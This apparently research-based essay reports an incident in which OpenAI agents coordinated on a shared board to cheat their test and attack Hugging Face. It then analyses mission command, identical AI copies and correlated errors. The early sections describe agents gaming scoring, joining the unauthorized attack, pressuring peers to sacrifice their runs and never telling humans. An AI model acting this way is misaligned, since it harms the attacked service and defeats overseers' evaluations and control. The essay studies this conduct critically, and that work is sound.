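About five hours later, a second agent had the same trouble with the long list and created its own mailbox, apparently without knowing about the first. It posted instructions for using the mailbox. A few minutes later, it wanted to answer another agent working on the same task, but that agent had no mailbox, so the second agent went back to the main list. After another five hours, the other agent wrote to the new mailbox and later set up its own. More agents then copied the idea. One looked into another agent's mailbox, reasoned that a short list would be easier to read, and made a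 mailbox that eventually held 124 entries. In all, about 19,500 messages went through mailboxes.

The second mailbox probably caught on because its owner explained it and had a regular correspondent. The first was just as good an idea.

On the morning of 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Another agent then began signing its messages using a pair of keys. The agent keeps one key secret and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key wrote a message. By the end of that day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

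At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even checking a signature could prove only that two messages came from the same agent. A soldier who verifies an order's sender also knows the sender's rank, but the board had no rule about whose signed instructions took priority.

### The absent owner

Agents that shared files and machines developed a few one-word rules to avoid undoing one another's work. An agent used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action. An owner was the only agent supposed to change a particular shared item.

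One small team kept a file in shared storage that only its owner, an agent the others called B, was supposed to write to. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Another agent, D, had a copy and tested that it worked, but hesitated to restore it. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" it asked in its reasoning. D looked for a precedent and found that a third agent, C, had once waited for a time before acting in a similar emergency. D decided to do the same and announced a countdown so that others could veto the plan. Nobody did, and D restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would leave the file alone and monitor it.

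D's conduct would satisfy the Prussian regulations of 1906. The rule no longer fit the circumstances, D could not reach the owner, and it reported what it did. It also gave notice before acting, which officers in the field rarely had time to do. The method's weakness is that it treats silence as consent, so it protects the group only if agents who might object have time to read the notice. Another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, received none and went ahead.

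A veto could also work when an agent openly asked for one. An agent that had gained access to an email account wanted to write to the owner of a private dataset, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, the manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had probably itself taken part in the attack.

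B and D's file was part of a scheme to cheat on the test, so their careful teamwork served a purpose that OpenAI had forbidden. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, asks separately whether such a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are accurate, and whether it stays within its authorized bounds.

### Lost work and shared mistakes

The rules often failed. One agent posted a HOLD on a shared store of code, then found that someone had changed the code anyway, so its planned job would now run the wrong program. Another noted that many agents were ignoring a hold that it was still respecting. Agents also repeated one another's work, as the coordinator had complained.

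Rumours also caused trouble. The agents' machines sometimes restarted without warning and lost recent work. One agent guessed from very little evidence that the restarts came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next one. Others quickly pointed out that the forecast was wrong. Later an agent made a similar forecast and persuaded several others to hurry their plans, but no wave of restarts came at the predicted time.

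The agents wasted the most effort on a mistake about the test itself. Within hours of the board's opening, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they concluded from a published paper about the test that the scoring system would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI had not included that check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. They had read the same paper, and most of them were copies of the same model. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others its score.

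Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But it never achieved its main aim during the days they studied, and they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats the same events as days of sustained joint work, and asks what such agents would do if people deliberately gave them a useful problem. The July records can't settle that question, because nobody ran the same tasks with the board closed.

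### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments endangered the agents that carried them out. On 9 July, at another agent's urging, an agent agreed to try restarting its own machine and promised to report the result. It made the attempt but never reported back, and its transcript ends there. Within ten minutes other agents were worried, and soon they were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

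The coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One recruit promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the recruit had already lost its chance of a good score and that the result would "save hundreds". The recruit weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value to others and decided to go ahead, although the researchers could not confirm that it did. An agent with a very large budget left also gave in to this kind of pressure, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

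Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, because the group was mistaken about how scoring worked. They believed they were giving up almost nothing, so their volunteering is weaker evidence of altruism than it first appears. Better evidence comes from agents that set up experiments whose results would reach the board only after their own runs had ended. One wrote in its reasoning that the results were "not useful to us" but would go to the group, and added the experiment anyway. Wijk and colleagues also noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. However, the agent that had first proposed these experiments dismantled its own experiment minutes before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the gain.

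The group also drew in over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were already using the board when the attack began. Many recognized that the attack lay outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes another refusal from OpenAI's report: "clearly unethical. We won't". At most six agents considered telling a human, and none did. Some took their worries to the board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

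### After the coordinators stopped

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably shut them down. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the researchers' AI analysts had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Activity on the attack then fell sharply, well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

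The fall resembles the collapse that air planners hope to cause by striking an enemy's leaders, but the records don't show whether the loss of leaders caused it. The shutdown also removed many ordinary participants, and the attack had failed to produce the information about scoring that most of them wanted. Any of these three causes could have reduced activity by itself.

Coordination also outlasted the coordinators. On 13 July the agent that had introduced signatures directed much of the remaining work. After the period under study, a later group of agents found the board and learned to sign from the messages there. Most of the agents that invented the practice had stopped running, but the written record let the new group continue it, just as the founder's notes had let its successor carry on.

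### Why the agents cooperated

A shared aim explains much of the cooperation. Agents with impossible tasks needed a way around the same scoring system, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 per cent. This is consistent with agents seeking help when they were stuck, but it doesn't explain why they kept helping when they had nothing to gain.

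The shared model is another possible explanation. The first message on the board was so cryptic that an outsider could barely have understood it, yet other agents replied at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already shared most of the context. Agents also invented the mailbox twice, separately, which supports this explanation, although a folder is an obvious remedy for a long list. The agents did not need to be identical to work together, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the researchers' main set. But both models came from one company and probably shared much of their training.

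OpenAI had also trained the main model to cooperate. Its report, as quoted by CyberScoop, lists "persistence and multiagent collaboration" among the aims of that training. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the incident, tested a related idea by telling agents in their instructions that they had been trained to collaborate. With that instruction, they contacted other agents much more often. The study calls this crude evidence, and an instruction is a poor substitute for months of training.

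The model may even have learned this particular habit. OpenAI trained it while agents were already leaving one another notes without permission. In one note, from 12 May, an agent asked any other agent that found a missing file to upload it. If training rewarded agents that used such notes, the July agents had less to invent than their excitement at finding the board suggests.

Later experiments suggest that a group can start without special training. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents with a shared place to write can coordinate through it even when nobody has told them to collaborate or that others can see it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one line in a configuration file that listed a shared board was enough. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) summarizes OpenAI as saying that unauthorized communication "usually"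 began when an agent was storing notes for itself. Simon compares this to people who lose their normal means of communication in a disaster. They gather on whatever channel still works and improvise roles and rules there without any common training.

A shared problem and a shared place to write therefore seem enough to start cooperation. Training to collaborate could plausibly explain why so many agents helped others to their own detriment, and common training could explain why they understood one another so quickly. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this on the main model, because the company has cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

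### Reading the record with one of the participants

Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, often many millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the agents under investigation. The work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The AI agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, then followed up the results.

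The AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. One missed a large part of the data while preparing a graph. They also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which the researchers warn may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". The agents on the board often wrote as if they belonged to an orderly organization with teams, phases and deadlines, so an analyst that believed them would have found more order than there was. The researchers saw no sign that the analysts lied, but doubt they would have caught a lie.

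OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Some findings depend on the analysts much more than others. The number of messages comes from the board's files. In a random sample of 100 messages, the analysts traced 93 to the exact step at which an agent wrote them, and matched nearly all the rest to an agent. The coordinator's 10 per cent share of assignments is less certain because it compares counts from two ways of classifying messages. The reasons agents gave for joining the attack are less certain still because the researchers had no time to check the analysts' labels in detail.

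## Whether identical AI copies meet the conditions of mission command

Agents on the July message board could follow even a cryptic note, probably because most of them were copies of one model. Mission command depends on the same ability, because a commander who leaves the method to his subordinates needs them to fill the gaps in his order in compatible ways. The Prussian army needed decades of schooling to produce officers who mostly did this. Copies of an AI model seem able to do it from the moment they start.

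### The argument from identical copies

An officer who loses contact with a neighbouring unit has to guess what its commander will do from what he knows of that commander and the manual they both studied. An AI copy can instead consider what it would do in the other agent's place, which should give a good forecast because both run on the same model. The two don't need to have worked together, and a replacement is as predictable as the agent it replaces. If the orchestrator is also a copy, it can foresee how its subordinates will interpret an order before sending it. Orders could then be very short, and mission command should work better for copies than it ever has for people.

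Identical AI copies have a possible human precedent. According to *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), Moltke overcame the difficulty of directing huge armies by developing "interchangeable officers" who could predict one another's actions without direct communication.

Writers on AI had reached a similar idea by different reasoning. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman considered programs that imitate human brains closely enough to do people's jobs. He argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human organizations lose effort because their members want different things, and that a group of identical programs with one goal would avoid this loss. The economist Robin Hanson, in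 *The Age of Em* (2016), expected copies of the same person to trust one another more than they trusted strangers.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to companies. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) argues that people think too much about how clever a single AI will be and overlook what AIs gain from being digital. A firm can copy its best worker, combine what several copies have learned, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Patel developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and he is only 25 per cent confident in the overall picture.

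These writers make two separate claims, that copies will want the same things and that they will understand things the same way. Mission command requires both to be true, and it also requires the commander to share the aim and understanding.

### The principles one at a time

Hepworth and colleagues use an invented story to examine the principles of mission command. A soldier is badly wounded and no aircraft can reach him, so his commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The commander chooses a partly hidden route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when a later message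 reaches him.

Hepworth and colleagues compare their verdicts with those Robert Bunker published in 2020. Bunker gave four "Yes and No" answers, and they change all four to yes.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not assessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as a working model of the mission |
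| Mission orders and commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

The story describes what a machine would have to do, but it isn't evidence that any machine does it, because its writers chose the ending. It also has only one vehicle and one human commander, so it doesn't show what happens when a thousand identical machines receive the same order.

Copies make competence easier to check. An army has to judge its captains one by one, but testing one copy provides information about all those with the same tools and instructions. A 2026 proposal in War on the Rocks to command AI agents as subordinates, by a writer with a military career in cyber operations, recommends qualifying agents separately for each kind of task because their abilities are so uneven. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six and failed twice at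 a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Copies are also likely to share the same weaknesses, whereas in a company of soldiers somebody can usually do what the captain can't.

Hepworth and colleagues reject mutual trust between a commander and a vehicle because the vehicle cannot trust the commander, though they think the commander's confidence in the vehicle is enough. Identical copies come closer to mutual trust, if trust means only that each can predict how the others will respond. But being able to predict other copies does not let an agent verify that a message came from one of them or that its facts are right. The July agents had to invent signatures to verify who sent a message.

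Agents can already take orders in ordinary language that state a purpose and limits. An essay in War on the Rocks describes dozens of agents that its writer runs on home computers, as a hobby, to find and buy underpriced AI hardware. It reports that the agents keep working within the stated intent when their commander is unreachable, but it gives no count of their mistakes, so it is only an encouraging anecdote.

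Initiative is harder for many copies than for one vehicle. Suppose 20 vehicles are carrying wounded soldiers along the same road when the tree falls. If each shows the initiative that Hepworth and colleagues praise, and all 20 choose the same side track as the best detour, they block it.

Identical copies can also multiply risk. Some writers consider machines well suited to accepting risk because machines can quantify it. Suppose a shortcut has one chance in 1,000 of causing a serious accident. A single agent may sensibly accept those odds, but if 1,000 copies make the same judgement and each takes the shortcut once, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If half of them had been more cautious and declined, it would be 39 per cent. Armies get some of this variety without planning for it, because officers differ in temperament.

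### The same model in different situations

Copies begin with the same training but then read different things. Suppose a shop's website stops working, and two copies initially consider an attack and an ordinary fault equally likely. Copy A reads the server's records and finds a burst of failed logins, which is nine times as likely in an attack as in a fault. Copy B reads the engineers' messages and learns that they installed an update minutes before the failure, which is nine times as likely in a fault as in an attack. A now puts the chance of an attack at 90 per cent, and B puts it at 10 per cent. A disconnects the site to keep intruders out while B tries to restart it.

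Neither copy has reasoned badly, and each would have reached the other's conclusion from the other's evidence. If the two clues are independent and the copies share them, the odds return to even, and both copies can see that they need more information before acting.

The example also shows that an agent cannot always predict a copy by asking what it would do itself. A would disconnect the site and expects B to do the same, but B does not, because it has not seen the failed logins. To predict B, A has to know what B has read, and neighbouring units lose this kind of information when communications fail. In September 1914 Kluck and the commanders beside him had the same schooling and still worked against one another, partly because each saw a different part of the campaign.

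Agents can fill gaps in what each of them knows more easily than generals could, by reading one another's records. But this is communication, and the claimed advantage of copies was that they would need less of it. Shared training lets copies send shorter messages but doesn't remove the need for them. If agent A noticed some logins that mattered, it could tell agent B in one line, and B would understand their significance.

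### Coordinating without messages

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how well copies coordinate when they cannot communicate. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name something from each of twelve categories, such as a city, a colour or a month. The instruction was to give any valid answer, to give the same answer as an unseen partner, or to give a different answer from the partner's. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, and the researchers calculated how often two answers would match.

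| Instruction | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies were more than twice as good as people at matching each other's answers, partly because their answers were already similar and partly because they changed them in order to match. The models chose 1 about 6 per cent of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79 per cent of the time when they had to match. People do something similar when they have to meet in Paris without having agreed on a place, and each thinks of the Eiffel Tower.

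The copies were much worse than people at giving different answers when told to, and on average more than a quarter of pairs still matched. Results varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma3-27B matched 93 per cent of the time when told to differ, about as often as when told to match, while copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 12 per cent of the time when told to differ and 85 per cent when told to match.

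Ballestero and colleagues show why copies have trouble choosing different answers. If two players each choose at random among n options, they match with probability 1/n, or about 8 per cent when choosing a month of the year. Two copies that receive identical instructions and never vary their answers will always match, however capable they are. Raising the randomness setting made copies better at choosing different answers and worse at choosing the same one. Asking a model to write a long list and pick from it at random also helped copies differ.

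The argument from copies suggests that agents would gain from knowing who their partners are. In another experiment, the researchers told some models that they were playing an identical copy and others that they were playing a person. This changed the models' written reasoning but, on average, had little effect on their results.

One-word answers differ greatly from a job with many steps, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Still, almost any operation involves both kinds of coordination. Companies A and B need to agree on why the tanks must cross the river but choose different fords. Copies that lose their orders could easily agree on the purpose and all arrive at the same ford. The simplest remedy is to make the copies different before they start, for example by giving each a number and a rule for which task that number takes.

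### Errors that copies share

Copies that choose the same city also tend to make the same mistake. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when one agent's errors don't help predict another's and 1 when the two always err together.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. Thirty answers from one model therefore contained about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Averaging the thirty reduced the typical error by 1.7 per cent, whereas averaging thirty independent answers centred on the truth would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent.

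The copies answered separately, so they did not influence one another. On any single question, their answers scattered independently around a common value, but that value was often far from the truth. All 15 models, for instance, overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93 per cent but left the shared error in place. A supervisor who saw the answers converge would probably have thought, wrongly, that they were becoming more accurate.

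Different models often make the same mistakes, so using a mix of them helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies the second. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 per cent for nine independent judges of the same ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

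Small differences in training don't make copies independent either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two AI judges whose training differed only in its random starting point, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when they were wrong.

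None of these studies gave agents orders to carry out, and Fortuna and Bertalanič used fairly small models. A company can't use the studies' figures to estimate how often its agents will misread an instruction, but the figures make it very unlikely that copies misread instructions independently.

### One order and 1,000 readers

Suppose an orchestrator sends one order to 1,000 copies, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misreading it. The expected number of misreadings is 100 however correlated the errors are, but a higher correlation makes the actual number vary more widely around 100.

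If n copies each misread the order with probability p, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of misreadings is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each copy contributes a variance of p(1 − p), so n copies with independent errors have a total variance of np(1 − p). Correlation between each copy's errors and those of the other n − 1 copies multiplies this total by the factor in square brackets. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance. Here np(1 − p) is 90, so independent errors give a standard deviation of about 9.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 500.5 and the standard deviation is about 212.

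| Correlation | Expected misreadings | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 212 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1 |

The last column is n divided by the factor in brackets, the same calculation Kohli used to get 2.2 votes from nine models. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a test on a few dozen agents would probably miss, more than triples the standard deviation.

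At a correlation of 1, all 1,000 copies read nine orders out of ten correctly and all misread the tenth. One simple way to get a correlation of 0.5 is for each copy to have a 71 per cent chance of adopting a common reading and otherwise to read the order for itself, with a 10 per cent chance of error. About 29 copies then misread the order when the common reading is right, which happens nine times in ten, and about 736 misread it when the common reading is wrong.

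How much this matters depends on how the harm adds up. If each misreading spoils one customer's refund, using identical copies doesn't change the average of 100 spoiled refunds per order. Suppose instead that the other agents can notice and repair up to 150 misreadings, but a larger number overwhelms them. The chance of passing 150 is less than one in a million if the errors are independent, but one in ten if their correlation is 1.

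Sameness is an advantage when a single mistake ruins the whole job. If 1,000 copies must each carry out one step correctly, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the order, the chance that none misreads it is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero, when their errors are independent. When they all read the order the same way, the chance is 90 per cent.

Sameness also makes misreadings easier to find in advance. Sherman's reply to Grant showed only how Sherman had understood the letter. If copies read alike, a person can ask one of them to restate the order and learn how nearly all of them will understand it. If that person caught nine in ten misreadings before the order went out, the copies would act on a false reading about once in 100 orders instead of once in ten. The restatement has to go to a person, or at least to a different model, because another copy would probably approve the same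 mistake. It also has to cover the doubtful cases, since a copy can repeat an order word for word and still misunderstand what to do when the plan fails.

### Whose intent do the copies carry out?

Suppose the head of a customer service department tells 1,000 copies of an AI to "clear the backlog by Friday", meaning that they should resolve the complaints. The copies all take "clear" to mean that no complaint should remain open, so they send each customer a polite form letter and close the file. They coordinate almost perfectly, since they divide the complaints without overlap and each correctly predicts what the others will do. They finish on Wednesday, but they haven't done what she wanted.

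A Prussian commander had usually gone through the same schooling as his subordinates, but a person who commands AI copies has not been trained as they were. The copies' ability to predict one another helps them coordinate, but it does not help her predict them. Human subordinates might also have alerted her sooner to an ambiguous order, because one of them would probably have read it differently from the others and asked about it.

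*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models and people find different things obvious. More than 20 models answered questions from two earlier experiments with people, in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players had to choose the same option without communicating. The models often did as well as the people, but they did clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, where people used several kinds of cue and the models favoured the most central option. More reasoning did not help, and when one model deliberated longer, it often picked the first option on the list. Asking models to choose the option with the most cultural meaning for people raised their performance to the human level or above.

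The researchers measured agreement on arbitrary choices, which is much simpler than obeying an order. Their result still suggests that an instruction to consider what a person would find natural can reduce the difference, at least when the person giving the order knows the difference exists.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, doubts that a clear statement of intent is enough when lives are at stake. In her example, a commander believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks an agent to find out which. The agent decides which sensors to consult, which conflicting reports to believe and when it has enough evidence, then names a truck and a probability. The commander still makes the final decision, but the agent has already made most of the judgments behind it. She concludes that, under present or foreseeable conditions, militaries cannot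 justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage a battle where people may die, though she considers a ban unrealistic.

One objection is that commanders have always delegated interpretation under mission command. Generals have long relied on staff officers to sift reports, and Moltke let Alvensleben judge for himself whether Fransecky needed him. Davidovic's argument is strongest where the rules require human judgment, which a staff officer supplies and an agent does not. Her argument also concerns a different job from the one Hepworth and colleagues describe. Their vehicle carries out an intent the commander has already formed, while the agent looking for the hostage shapes the information he uses to form it. Delegation to the agent is harder to defend and harder to check.

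Responsibility doesn't pass down to agents. According to War on the Rocks, a soldier becomes answerable by accepting a place in the chain of command, but an agent does not, so its commander is responsible for every risk it takes. According to the proposal, agents running on a vendor's computers also answer to the vendor as well as to the unit. The vendor can change or withdraw the model, and so can a government. In 2026, US federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's models, and a decision of that kind removes every copy at once.

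The writer therefore wants units to have their own models, which they can examine and retrain, and runs the hobby agents on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Having its own model lets a unit control whether the model runs and what it can access. But Alibaba's training shaped how the agents interpret orders before the writer gave them any. The writer's answer is to restrict the agents' tools and keep a way to switch them off. This limits the damage from a misread order but doesn't make misreading less likely.
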